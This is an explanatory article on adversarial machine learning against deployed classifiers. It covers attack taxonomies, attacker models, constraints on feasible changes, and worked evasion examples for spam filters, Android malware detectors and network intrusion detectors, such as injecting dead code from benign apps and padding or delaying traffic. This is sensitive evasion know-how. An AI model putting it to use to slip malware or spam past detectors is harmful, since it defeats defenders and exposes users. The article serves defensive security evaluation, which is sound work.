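# How attackers probe and evade a deployed classifier, and how limits on what they can change restrain them

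## What an attacker can influence, and when

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. In machine learning, an algorithm derives the sorting rule from labelled examples. Spam filters, virus scanners and network intrusion detectors often work this way, and all of them face people who profit when the rule fails. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on such systems and defences against them. Some attackers tamper with the examples from which the classifier learns. Others send the trained classifier inputs designed to get the wrong label, often after testing it to see where it errs. The success of this second kind of attack depends on what the tests reveal and on which parts of an input the attacker can change without defeating its purpose. For example, a spam email altered to pass a filter must still advertise something.

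### A spam filter in numbers

Most of the security work concerns binary classifiers, which assign one of two labels. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) use "positive" for malicious and "negative" for benign. For a spam filter, a false positive is a legitimate email marked as spam, and a false negative is a spam email that the filter lets through. Some filters have a third label, such as the "unsure" label in SpamBayes, a popular statistical spam filter. Barreno and colleagues still use two labels because the distinction that matters in most systems is between messages the user will see and messages the user will never see.

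The filter computes on features, which are numbers that describe the email. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, describe a plain version. (The paper first came out in a journal in April 2014.) The designer fixes a list of n words, and the feature xᵢ is 1 if word i occurs in the email and 0 if it does not. A linear classifier then gives each word a weight wᵢ and computes

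g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + w₀.

The classifier labels an email legitimate if g(x) is below zero and spam otherwise. The constant w₀ sets the threshold, since it labels an email spam exactly when the weights of the email's words add up to −w₀ or more.

Suppose "pills" has weight 3, "free" 1, "meeting" −2 and "attached" −1.5, with w₀ = −1. An email that offers free pills scores 3 + 1 − 1 = 3, and the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds a line saying that the agenda for the meeting is attached, the score drops to −0.5 and the email goes through with the offer intact. Changing a malicious input so that the classifier labels it legitimate is called evasion. The spammer changes a real email, in what researchers call the problem space. This affects the label by changing the email's representation in the feature space, the numerical description that the filter computes on.

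A lower threshold catches more spam but also blocks more legitimate mail. Biggio and colleagues consider blocking a legitimate email much worse than letting spam through, so a designer will tend to set the threshold high and accept some spam. Real filters can be more elaborate than a weighted sum. SpamBayes, as described in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), estimates for each token (roughly, each word) how likely an email containing it is to be spam. It then uses a statistical test to combine these estimates and compares the result with two thresholds to choose among its three labels.

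### Two phases and one assumption

The weights come from the training phase. The defender collects emails with known labels, and a learning algorithm searches a family of possible classifiers for the one that minimises

Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f),

where the sum runs over the training emails x with their true labels y. The loss ℓ penalises wrong answers, ρ penalises complicated classifiers, and λ sets the balance between the two. The result is a fixed function f. In the classification phase, which other authors call test time, inference or deployment, f labels new emails whose true labels nobody has supplied.

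Low error on old emails is a reason to expect low error on new ones only if the new ones resemble the old. This condition is usually stated as stationarity, which means that training data and later data come from the same probability distribution. Standard tests build in this condition by drawing the test emails from the same collection as the training emails. In k-fold cross-validation, for instance, the designer splits the collected data into k parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. The resulting score is a fair estimate of how the filter will do on more mail of the same kind, but it doesn't measure how the filter will do on mail that somebody has rewritten to beat it.

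Barreno and colleagues see the central problem as learning from data whose stationarity an attacker can break at will. Biggio and colleagues conclude that the classical evaluation procedure therefore cannot assess security. They also distinguish this problem from ordinary drift, such as the slow change in what people write emails about. The usual test for drift is whether the classifier recovers quickly after a change, while a security evaluation has to find the damaging changes before the classifier goes into use.

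### Three axes for sorting attacks

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) proposed a way to sort attacks on learning systems that most later work has kept in some form. They use "attack" only for attacks on the learner, and call a break-in to the computer it protects an "intrusion". The 2010 paper refined the scheme, which has three axes.

*Influence* describes whether an attack affects training. A causative attack, now more often called poisoning, does so through control over the training data. An exploratory attack exploits the classifier's errors without affecting training.

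*Security violation* refers to the kind of harm an attack causes. In an integrity violation, the classifier accepts malicious inputs as legitimate, producing false negatives. In an availability violation, the system denies service to legitimate inputs, usually through false positives.

*Specificity* is how narrow the attacker's goal is. It ranges from targeted attacks, which aim at one particular input, to indiscriminate attacks, which succeed with any input in a broad class.

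The axes are independent, so they yield at least eight classes. Barreno and colleagues illustrate them with a spam filter. In a causative integrity attack, the spammer plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both messages contain the same words, so a filter based only on which words occur treats them the same. If it trains on the harmless one as legitimate mail, the advertisement will later get through. In a causative availability attack, the attacker sends spam stuffed with ordinary words. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and begins to block normal mail.

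According to Huang and colleagues, the attacks that spammers are known to use against deployed filters tend to be exploratory integrity attacks. The spammer alters headers or swaps common spam words for rarer synonyms until the filter no longer recognises the message as spam. In a targeted attack, the spammer has to get one particular advertisement through. In an indiscriminate attack, the spammer tries changes on several campaigns and uses whichever passes, though the number of attempts may itself look unusual.

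In one example of an exploratory availability attack, the attacker sends out a large spam campaign with the victim's address forged as the sender, and the victim's inbox fills with bounce messages, vacation replies and angry complaints. The filter is correct to pass these messages because none of them are spam, but the victim still can't find the real mail. Barreno and colleagues concede that exploratory availability attacks on the learning component itself are uncommon. They suspect that an attacker who wants to deny service but can't influence training can find easier ways to do it. They describe two possible attacks. If a filter spends a long time analysing pictures, an attacker can send it many pictures and delay everyone's mail. If an intrusion prevention system blocks any host that sends intrusions, an attacker can send intrusions that seem to come from a legitimate host to get that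 host blocked.

The meaning of "availability" has changed, which matters when comparing evaluations. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues used it to mean so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes unusable. By 2010 the emphasis was on false positives. The 2011 paper by Huang and colleagues gives the broad definition in its list of terms and the narrow one in the explanation below. It also adds a third violation, privacy, in which the attacker uses the classifier's responses to infer confidential information from the learning process.

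### The exploratory game, move by move

Barreno and colleagues model the scheme as a game between a defender and an attacker. The influence axis determines which moves are available, while security violation and specificity determine how serious each error is.

The defender moves first and chooses a learning procedure H before any training. For example, H could be a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, together with its settings and a plan for tuning them.

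The attacker moves second and chooses a procedure A_E for producing the inputs that the classifier will face. For example, the attacker might replace the ten most suspicious words in a message with synonyms, or send test messages until one gets through and then send that one a million times.

The rest is calculation:

1. Draw a training set X from the training distribution P_T.
2. Train the classifier: f = H(X).
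3. Run the attacker's procedure, which yields the distribution of inputs to classify: P_E = A_E(X, f).
4. Draw an evaluation set E from P_E.
5. Add up the cost C(x, f(x), y) over all inputs x in E, where y is the true label.

In the third line, A_E takes the training data X and the classifier f as arguments. How much of X and f the attacker's procedure can use depends on the setting, and ranges from complete knowledge of both to only a rough idea of what ordinary email looks like. Barreno and colleagues generally assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, and when unsure they prefer to overestimate the attacker.

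The cost function C measures how bad each kind of mistake is for the defender. For simplicity, Barreno and colleagues assume that every cost to the defender is an equal gain to the attacker, though their argument does not need this. The high costs are on false negatives in an integrity attack and on false positives in an availability attack. In a targeted attack, they apply to only a few inputs.

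Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the defender assigns a loss of 1 to each missed spam and 10 to each blocked legitimate email, and that E contains 100 emails of each kind. Without an attack, the filter f misses 5 spams and blocks 1 legitimate email, for a total loss of 15. If the attacker then rewords the spam so that the filter misses 60, the loss rises to 70. The filter f is the same in both cases, and each reworded message keeps its label y because it is still spam.

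In the causative game, the attacker also chooses a procedure A_T that shapes the training distribution P_T, and so influences the training data X and the classifier f learned from it. Huang and colleagues combine both games into one with two attack procedures, one for training and one for evaluation. An exploratory attacker uses only the evaluation procedure.

Both games are one-shot, but real filters go through many rounds, and many of them retrain on mail that arrived since the last round. A disguised spam message sent only to get past the current filter may then end up in the next training set, possibly with the wrong label. Whether an attack stays exploratory therefore depends partly on how the defender collects training data, and an evaluator who wants to assume an exploratory attacker should first check what the system retrains on.

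### Probing is optional, and the classifier stays as it was

An exploratory attack need not probe the classifier, although the name and the 2006 definition suggest that it does. In that definition, Barreno and colleagues describe attackers who discover information by techniques "such as probing the learner or offline analysis". Their 2010 version covers any attack that exploits misclassifications and does not influence training. The attacker's procedure, A_E, may send inputs to the classifier and use the labels it returns. They call this a probing attack. They add that an attacker with enough prior knowledge of the training data and the algorithm may find damaging inputs without probing.

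Some exploratory attacks have an exploration phase, in which the attacker tests the classifier, and others don't. For example, one spammer might pad an advertisement with phrases from ordinary business letters and send it out without testing anything. Another might open an account behind the same filter, mail forty variants to it, and use the variant that arrives. Those forty test messages make up the second spammer's exploration phase. Each one is a probe (also called a query), and the probe budget is the number of probes the spammer can send before running out of money or time, or before somebody closes the account. A defence that only stops probing would not affect the first spammer.

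In the taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues, the influence axis is about whether the attacker reaches the training data. An exploratory attack changes the inputs and therefore the errors, but leaves the learned classifier as it was, as in the sum above. Huang and colleagues state explicitly that this attacker does not influence the learned classifier. The claim in a widely copied summary of the taxonomy that an attack can influence the classifier by disrupting the classification phase is therefore wrong in Barreno and colleagues' terms, or at best badly worded.

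After a causative attack, the defender can look for tainted training data, remove it and retrain. An exploratory attack leaves the training data and weights unchanged, so restoring a backup brings back the same filter with the same weak spots. To deal with those, the defender needs a different classifier, different features, or limits on what the attacker can send or observe.

### Describing the attacker

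The three axes classify attacks but don't describe an attacker in enough detail to simulate one. To make simulation possible, Biggio and colleagues specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and assume that the attacker pursues the goal rationally within the limits of the other two. The best attack strategy then follows from this description.

The evaluator defines the attacker's goal as a quantity to maximise or minimise, based on the security violation and the specificity of the attack. An indiscriminate integrity attacker may want to maximise the fraction of malicious inputs that pass. A targeted privacy attacker may want to recover one user's stored biometric trait from the system's answers, using as few queries as possible.

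Knowledge has five items and capability has four. The right-hand column below fills them in for an imagined spammer who has no inside information but owns an account behind the filter.

| Item | What the evaluator must state | The imagined spammer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k.i | Knowledge of the training data | Has ordinary email of their own, not the defender's collection |
| k.ii | Knowledge of the feature set | Guesses that words matter, does not know which |
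| k.iii | Knowledge of the learning algorithm and the kind of decision function | Knows it if the filter is a public product |
| k.iv | Knowledge of the decision function itself and its parameters | Does not know the weights or the threshold |
| k.v | Feedback from the classifier | Sees which test messages reach the inbox |
| c.i | Influence: causative or exploratory | Exploratory |
| c.ii | Whether and how far the attack shifts the class priors, meaning the share of each class in the data | Can raise the share of spam by sending more |
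| c.iii | How many inputs of each class the attacker controls, and which | Their own spam, no legitimate email |
| c.iv | Which features the attacker can change, and how far | Most words, as long as the offer stays readable |

The knowledge items overlap. In the spam scenario that Biggio and colleagues work through, the attacker knows the features, the form of the classifier and every weight. They remark that the training data and the feedback would then add no information. An attacker who has the weights can compute the label of any email without querying the classifier. The spammer in the table lacks the weights (k.iv) but, with enough probes, can use the feedback (k.v) to make up for part of that missing knowledge.

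Biggio and colleagues advise making realistic and minimal assumptions about what can stay fully hidden from the attacker, rather than filling in the knowledge column with whatever the defender hopes to keep secret. Item c.iv covers the data-manipulation constraints, which limit what the attacker can change in an input. For instance, the attacker may be unable to alter two features separately, or a change may break the input's malicious function.

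### The same ideas in NIST's vocabulary

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a reference taxonomy, partly with the stated aim of giving the field a common language. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), treats predictive systems, which include classifiers, separately from generative ones such as chatbots. Its terms for predictive systems include near equivalents of most of the older terms.

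| Barreno, Huang, Biggio and their colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
| --- | --- |
| Classification phase, operation | Deployment stage |
| Exploratory attack | Deployment-time attack |
| Exploratory integrity attack | Evasion attack |
| Causative attack | Poisoning attack, training-time attack |
| Availability violation | Availability breakdown |
| Privacy violation | Privacy compromise |
| Changing the inputs to classify | Testing data control |
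| Probing | Query access |

Some of these pairs match only roughly. NIST's definition of poisoning includes direct tampering with a model's parameters, whereas the causative attacks of Barreno and colleagues work through training data. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as any interference that makes the system produce the predictions the attacker wants. That definition might well cover a merchant who tricks a filter into blocking a competitor's mail. Barreno and colleagues would classify the same act under availability, because the error is a false positive.

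"Targeted" is the most confusing term because its meaning varies, even within a single report. In the NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues, an evasion attack is targeted if the attacker chooses which wrong label the input will get, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. This distinction disappears for a binary filter, since each input has only one wrong label. Barreno and colleagues had earlier used "targeted" to mean that the attacker has a particular input in mind. The NIST report uses the word in nearly this older sense for "targeted poisoning", which affects a few chosen samples.

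Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities: training data control, model control, testing data control, label limit, source code control and query access. Label limit is really a restriction, because an attacker under it cannot set the labels of training examples. The list separates altering inputs (testing data control) from probing (query access), a distinction that the word "exploratory" tends to obscure.

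Attackers fall into three grades according to how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge, including the training data and model architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge, but may have query access. A gray-box attacker is anywhere in between, for instance knowing how the system turns raw inputs into features but not knowing the parameters. These labels are useful but too coarse to reproduce an experiment from. Two gray-box evaluations can differ on every item from k.i to k.v, so readers can't tell from the label alone what the attacker knew.

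Vassilev and colleagues also give each attack type an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion. NIST's web page for the document has a June 2025 note about an error on page x, where the index of these identifiers begins, so it is worth checking the site before quoting one.

### From a description to a measurement

Designers have mostly reacted to attacks. When a new kind of spam appears, they retrain the filter or add a feature that catches it. Biggio and colleagues want the designer to simulate that cycle before deploying the filter. Their procedure has four steps, which the designer repeats for each attacker worth considering.

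1. *Attack scenario.* State the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and work out the strategy that serves the goal best: how the class priors shift, what fraction of each class the attacker manipulates, and how the features change.
2. *Data model.* Translate the strategy into probability distributions for the training data and for the test data.
3. *Construction of the data sets.* Build a training set and a test set that follow those distributions.
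4. *Performance evaluation.* Train on the one, test on the other, and measure performance in the usual way.

The data model needs one device beyond ordinary statistics, a yes-or-no variable A that records whether the attacker has manipulated a given input. The inputs X of a class Y are then a mixture:

p(X | Y) = p(X | Y, A = yes) · p(A = yes | Y) + p(X | Y, A = no) · p(A = no | Y).

If a spammer disguises 30 per cent of the spam, then 30 per cent of the spam in the test set is disguised and the other 70 per cent is like the spam in the original collection. Stationarity still holds for everything the attacker has not touched. There is rarely a formula for what disguised spam looks like, so the designer simulates the attack to generate a stock of disguised spam and draws from it. The stock is limited if the simulation alters existing emails in a fixed way, because each spam email in the collection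 then yields only one disguised version.

For an exploratory attack, the third step changes only the malicious part of the test set. Because the training set stays the same, the designer can train the classifier once and test it against increasingly strong versions of the attack. At strength zero the test set contains no manipulated emails, so any difference from the ordinary test score means the simulation has an error.

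## Listing what the attacker can change in an input

A simulated attack needs a rule for which inputs the attacker could produce. The data-manipulation constraints, item c.iv in the scheme of Biggio and colleagues, outline that rule, but each system needs its own list of what the attacker can change. The list deserves as much care as the classifier, because a single entry can make the same classifier look unbreakable or very weak.

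### Who sets each feature

Huang and colleagues use an email as their example. The sender completely controls the content but only partly controls the route and arrival time, because these also depend on other people's servers. Relays, the servers that pass the message along, add information that the sender cannot control.

An evaluator can do this for any set of features by asking who or what sets each value, whether changing it forces a change in another feature, and whether it can both increase and decrease. Features fall into five kinds, depending on the answers.

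| Kind | Meaning | Example in an email |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freely changeable | The attacker can set any valid value | Words in the body |
| Partly controlled | The attacker influences the value, but so do other people or chance | Arrival time |
| Fixed | Somebody else sets the value | The text that a relay adds to the header |
| Linked | The value has to agree with other features | Message length, which grows with every added word |
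| One direction only | The attacker can raise the value but not lower it, or the reverse | Number of relay lines in the header: a spammer can forge extra ones before sending but can't delete those added later |

These kinds overlap. The sender controls a message's length only through its content, so a simulation that adds forty words has to raise the length too. When the attacker controls only part of a feature, whoever builds the simulation has to decide how to model the rest. For arrival time, the simulation could let the spammer choose when to send and then add a delay drawn from real mail.

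### A few inputs changed at will, or many changed slightly

The list also has to cover how many inputs the attacker can add or change. Huang and colleagues describe two models. In the insertion model, the attacker writes a small number of inputs with any content and adds them to the data. The evaluator measures the attack by how many added inputs it needs. In the alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the inputs, but each only to a limited degree, and the evaluator measures the attack by the size of the change.

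They used the insertion model for the spam filter SpamBayes, since a spammer can write any message but can send only a limited number. The alteration model suited a detector of unusual traffic volumes on Abilene, a backbone network. Each input to that detector was a slice of time described by 54 numbers, one for the traffic on each link. An attacker can't add a new slice of time and can only alter existing ones, which all contain other people's traffic.

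The type of feature also affects what the attacker can do. A word in SpamBayes is either present or absent, so the attacker can't change any one feature by much, but a single email can include a great many words. Abilene had few features, but each was a quantity that the attacker could change by a large amount. Huang and colleagues then ruled out most ways of changing them. Traffic could not exceed the capacity of a link. The attacker could not delay or discard existing traffic, and would not falsify the traffic reports that the detector relied on, because stealth was a major goal. The attacker could therefore only add traffic, so each feature could change in only one direction.

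Both studies concerned poisoning, and the insertion model needs amending to fit evasion. A poisoned email can contain anything, because it has served its purpose once the filter trains on it, but a spam email that evades the filter still has to sell something. The spammer writes every message in the campaign, as in the insertion model, but can't depart too far from the offer, as in the alteration model. Anyone evaluating evasion therefore needs to state both the number of inputs and the limit on each. Huang and colleagues add a restriction on class, because outsiders can usually create or change only malicious inputs, not legitimate mail.

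### The list as a set of allowed inputs

For a simulation, the evaluator can write the list as a set. If x is the original input, the allowed versions of it are

A(x) = { x′ : c(x, x′) ≤ B, and x′ obeys the domain rules }.

Here c(x, x′) is the cost of turning x into x′, and B is the attacker's budget. The cost could be the number of changed words, the largest change in any one feature, or an amount of money. The domain rules, which cover the rest of the list, require that fixed features keep their values, linked features stay consistent with each other, one-way features change only in their allowed direction, and every value has a valid type and falls within its valid range. The attack succeeds if the classifier labels some x′ in A(x) legitimate.

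Research on images relies mainly on a distance limit, because a small enough change to the pixels leaves the picture looking the same. In spam, a distance limit can't replace the domain rules, because the size of a change is a poor guide to whether the message keeps its meaning. Adding two hundred harmless words to the bottom of an email can leave the offer intact, while deleting one word can destroy it.

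A linear filter might have weights for five words and a bias (the constant w₀) of −0.5. As before, it classifies a message as legitimate if the score is below zero. The spam contains "free" and "winner", so its score is 2.0 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 3.0.

| Word | Weight | Possible change to this spam | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| free | +2.0 | Delete it | −2.0 |
| winner | +1.5 | Delete it | −1.5 |
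| invoice | −1.2 | Add it | −1.2 |
| meeting | −1.0 | Add it | −1.0 |
| regards | −0.4 | Add it | −0.4 |

The spammer needs to lower the score by more than 3.0. Since the words contribute independently and every change counts equally, the spammer can do this with the fewest changes by making the allowed change that lowers the score most, then the one that lowers it next most, and so on until the score falls below zero.

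- If any word may change, deleting "free" brings the score to 1.0 and deleting "winner" brings it to −0.5. The spam evades after two changes.
- If "free" must stay, deleting "winner" gives 1.5, adding "invoice" gives 0.3 and adding "meeting" gives −0.7. The spam evades after three changes.
- If both words must stay, adding all three harmless words lowers the score by only 2.6, to 0.4. The spam never evades, whatever the budget.

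The weights and the threshold are the same in every case. An evaluator who fixed the budget at two changes would find no evasion in either of the last two cases, and would miss that one more word evades the filter in one of them while no allowed change does in the other. It is better to raise the budget until the attack succeeds or runs out of allowed changes.

Deleting both "free" and "winner" evades the filter in the first case with the fewest changes, but if those words were the offer, the email no longer sells anything. Deleting "free" and adding "invoice" also takes two changes and gives a score of −0.2, but it keeps "winner". A simulation that ranks attacks only by score would not favor the second attack for keeping that word.

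### Why a change in features may match no real object

The attacks in the table change the numbers that represent an input, but a spammer has to send an actual email. Let φ be the program that turns a real object z, such as an email, into its features x = φ(z). An attack computed in feature space produces a change δ, and the attacker needs a real object z′ with φ(z′) = x + δ. Different emails can have the same features, so the attacker may have many choices of z′, but some combinations of features match no real object. Huang and colleagues listed this problem among the obstacles that theories of evasion leave out.

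Whether a real object can have the chosen features hardly matters when the features are five words, since a person can write an email with any combination of them, but it matters a great deal for software. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four constraints that a real evasive object must satisfy.

*Available transformations* are the edits the attacker can make to the object itself. For example, an attacker might be able to add code to a program but not remove any, because removing code could break the program.

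*Preserved semantics* means the altered object still does what the attacker built it to do. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave the same, so Pierazzi and colleagues define preserved semantics by a set of automated tests that both the original and the altered version must pass. The evaluator chooses the tests, and broken malware will pass a weak set.

*Plausibility* means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. Checking this usually takes human judgement. For example, researchers who disguised the authorship of source code asked developers whether the result looked hand-written.

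*Robustness to preprocessing* means that the attacker's change survives any processing of the input before it reaches the classifier. A mail system may strip invisible text, and an analysis tool may delete code that can never run. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier attack on Android malware detectors for lacking this robustness. The attack added entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components, and a check for unused permissions could remove them.

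Meeting these constraints tends to change features the attacker did not mean to change, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. If η is the change in these features, the real object has features x + δ + η instead of x + δ.

For example, suppose the spammer facing the five-word filter plans to replace "free" and add "invoice", for a score of −0.2. To make "invoice" look natural, the spammer pastes in a line from a real business letter: "The invoice is attached, feel free to call." This brings back the word "free", which adds 2.0, so the email scores 1.8. The planned feature vector was correct, and a plausible email with those features exists, but the pasted line gave this email different features.

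Software has many more links of this kind. Adding one call to a system function may require valid parameters, a class declaration and imported libraries, and each of these can switch on features of its own. The same code can also have different side effects in different programs. These effects don't necessarily move the input in the direction the attacker wants, so they may help or hurt the attack.

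Pierazzi and colleagues designed an attack on Android malware detection to meet all four constraints. It targets DREBIN, a linear classifier whose features record whether an app contains particular items, such as permissions, web addresses and components. The attack copies working pieces of code from harmless apps into the malware and removes nothing. The copied code sits behind conditions that are always false when the app runs, so the malware behaves as before. It is hard to tell that the conditions are false without running the app, so a tool that removes dead code will probably leave the copied code in place. The attack adds at most one new permission to an app, and none that Android's documentation classes as dangerous.

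The researchers measured the side effects of adding code in advance. For each of the 500 features that DREBIN weighted most strongly towards "harmless", they collected five pieces of code containing it. They inserted each piece into a nearly empty app and recorded every feature that appeared. Some pieces brought in so many suspicious features that they made the app look more malicious overall, so the attack leaves them out. When calculating how a piece of code would affect a particular malware app, the attack counts only the features that the app doesn't already have.

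They also installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, which they call a smoke test because it doesn't explore every path through an app. The main reason to think the apps still behave as before is the way they built the attack.

The experiment is also evidence against using the number of changed features as the attacker's cost. Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN, spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features to evade it. Pierazzi and colleagues report an average of more than 50. The attack that only edited the manifest changed at most 20, and under that limit Sec-SVM would look safe on average. But the attack that copies code adds many features at once, took under 100 seconds for most apps, and evaded both Sec-SVM and DREBIN. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features makes this defence look stronger than it is. The function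 c should measure something that actually constrains the attacker, such as time, money or the risk of breaking the program.

Feature-space attacks are still useful to an evaluator. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real evasive object can exist only if an evasive feature vector exists within the feature-space constraints. So if an exhaustive search of the allowed feature vectors finds no evasion, no real object will evade either, provided that the constraints exclude nothing a real object could do. Conversely, an evasive vector guarantees a real evasive object if the attacker can make every allowed feature change exactly, with no side effects. For the five-word filter with "free" and "winner" fixed, the exhaustive search covers eight combinations. With thousands of features, an exhaustive search may be infeasible, and an incomplete one is much weaker evidence that evasion is impossible.

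### Network traffic as a second case

Network intrusion detectors look for attacks in the traffic between machines. Many of them classify flows instead of reading the content, which is often encrypted. A flow is a summary of one exchange between two machines, with features such as its duration and the number of bytes sent. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) describes what an attacker can realistically know and do in this setting. The attacker already controls at least one machine inside the monitored network and wants to go unnoticed. The paper grades the attacker's power over five elements.

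| Element | Forms the power can take | How realistic it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Read access, write access or none | Reliable access is not very realistic |
| Feature set | No, partial or full knowledge | Partial knowledge is realistic, since detectors tend to use similar features |
| Detection model | No, partial or full knowledge | Any knowledge of its internals is unlikely |
| Oracle, meaning feedback on the attacker's inputs | None, limited or unlimited | Hard to obtain, though an attacker may be able to buy the same commercial product |
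| Manipulation depth | Changes to real traffic or to feature values | Changes to real traffic are realistic, direct changes to feature values are not |

They call the difference between problem space and feature space "manipulation depth" and illustrate it with flow duration. A researcher working in feature space increases a number, while an attacker working in problem space has to rewrite the malware to communicate more slowly, so that the detector computes a longer duration from the packets. The delays also lower the number of packets per second and may disrupt the malware's operation. To change the number directly, the attacker would have to take over the part of the detector that converts traffic into features.

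Many researchers work in feature space anyway, because they have tables of flows and not the malware that produced them. Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed attacks published up to March 2021 and found few that changed real traffic. They ask researchers working in feature space to check that linked features still agree and that no value is impossible. For instance, a TCP packet can't exceed 64 kilobytes, and some programs that record flows cut each flow off at a maximum duration.

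Attack methods borrowed from image research fail such checks easily. *FGSM*, the fast gradient sign method, shifts every feature a little in the direction that increases the classifier's error. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021) points out that this can add 0.1 to a feature whose only valid values are 0 and 1. The review also describes a link between features that together represent a category, such as the network protocol. Designers often use one yes-or-no feature for each possible protocol, and exactly one of them must be 1, so any change to the protocol has to switch one feature off and another on.

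In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, Li (2026) sorted all the features in five public data sets by how far the attacker can control them. Li's attacker controls the machine that starts the connection. Features that depend only on that machine, such as the number of bytes it sends, are directly controllable. Statistics over many flows, such as connection rates, are indirectly controllable, because the attacker can influence them by behaving differently for a while. Features that depend on the other machine, the network or the monitoring system are uncontrollable.

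| Data set | Features | Directly controllable | Indirectly controllable | Uncontrollable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSL-KDD | 41 | 20 | 9 | 12 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 41 | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 25 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 83 | 27 | 32 | 24 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 82 | 25 | 32 | 25 |

The attacker directly controls between about 30 and 56 per cent of the features, depending on the data set. An attack free to change all of them would therefore be using a good deal of control that this attacker lacks. Li scales every feature to run from 0 to 1 and defines the allowed inputs as

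The attacker starts from an input x with d features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They can change each directly controllable feature by at most ε, within that range, while every other feature keeps its original value. The set of inputs they can produce is therefore S(x, ε) = { x′ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ : |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε if feature j is directly controllable, and x′ⱼ = xⱼ otherwise }.

Here d is the number of features and ε is the largest allowed change in any one of them. This is the general form A(x) with a distance limit and a single domain rule. Li acknowledges that packet counts can come out fractional, that linked features can contradict each other, and that nothing checks whether the altered flow would still carry out the attack. For example, suppose a flow has 10 packets, 5,000 bytes and a mean packet size of 500 bytes. If the simulation raises the bytes to 8,000 and leaves the other two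 numbers alone, the resulting flow cannot exist, even though the simulation changed only a feature that the attacker controls.

The formula also lets every controllable feature decrease as easily as it increases, which Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) argue in *NetGuise* isn't true of network traffic. The attacker in their study disguises blocked traffic as an allowed application to get it past a censor, whose classifier decides from at most the first 30 packets of a connection. The attacker can pad a packet, but shrinking it may disrupt the connection and expose the attempt. The attacker can also delay a packet but can't send it before it has been generated. Wu and colleagues therefore allow only padding and delay, keep the number, order and direction of the packets, and cap packet size, extra bandwidth and extra delay. This rules out some disguises, since padding can't make an application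 with large packets look like one with small packets.

Their experiments also show a constraint that a list of features and ranges would miss, because it doesn't belong to any single feature. An evader working on live traffic has to decide what to do with each packet before seeing the next one. On one data set, this requirement cut the share of disguises that succeeded from 82.0 to 33.2 per cent.

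Li's and Wu's lists differ on whether the attacker can change traffic coming back from the other end. Li treats it as fixed because the attacker controls only the source. Wu and colleagues let the evader pad it because their evader has a cooperating relay on the far side of the censor. Each choice is reasonable for its attacker. Somebody scanning a stranger's server can't choose how many bytes it sends back, but malware that reports to its author's own server can, because the same person controls both ends. An evaluator who copies Li's list for that kind of malware will leave out changes the attacker could easily make.

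### How a wrong list shows

A list can be wrong by allowing too much. The simulation then counts impossible inputs as successful evasions, and the classifier looks weaker than it is. The cheapest check is to go through the successful inputs and look for values that can't occur. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) describes an attack that moves the features of malicious flows towards the average harmless flow, and warns that an unchecked version can produce negative byte counts and fractional packet counts. The study corrects for this with four rules:

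- no feature is negative;
- packet and byte counts are whole numbers;
- retransmitted bytes never exceed total bytes;
- the protocol and other categories stay fixed.

It adds that a flow can satisfy all four and still be one that no attacker could produce.

A stronger check is to build the real object, extract its features again and compare them with the planned ones. Any difference is a side effect, so the tester should use the label the classifier gives to the built object. The tester must then run the object to see whether it still works as intended. Intrusion detection researchers often omit this last step. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) found no comprehensive evaluation of whether the altered traffic in existing attacks was still malicious.

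A reported violation rate of zero may mean little, because it covers only the rules that the simulation enforces. Li reports 0 per cent and explains that the rate has to be zero because the program never changes the frozen features. A researcher who can't rebuild real traffic can still publish the result under a narrower claim. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri et al., 2026) does this for an attack on flow features with no protocol rules. It presents the attack as showing a weakness of the model in feature space and does not claim that every altered flow could exist as traffic.

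A list can also omit feasible changes, which makes the classifier look stronger than it is. This error is harder to notice because the only sign is fewer evasions in the simulation, with no strange inputs to inspect. Li's decision to freeze the indirectly controllable features has this effect, because by Li's definition a patient attacker can influence them.

The evaluator of the five-word filter made this kind of mistake. They decided that "free" and "winner" must stay because the reader has to see the offer, and concluded that the spam never evades. But the reader can understand "fr3e" and "w1nner", which are unknown to the filter and carry no weight. These two respellings lower the score to −0.5. The reader only had to recognise the words, but the evaluator required their two features to stay at 1. Huang and colleagues note that this sort of obfuscation is a popular way to get past spam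 filters.

The right entry depends on what happens before classification. If the mail system converts "fr3e" back to "free" before it computes the features, that respelling doesn't affect them. If it catches every such variant, the attacker can't change either feature, and the score can't fall below 0.4. A new spelling that the converter doesn't handle would let the attacker change the feature for "free" again.

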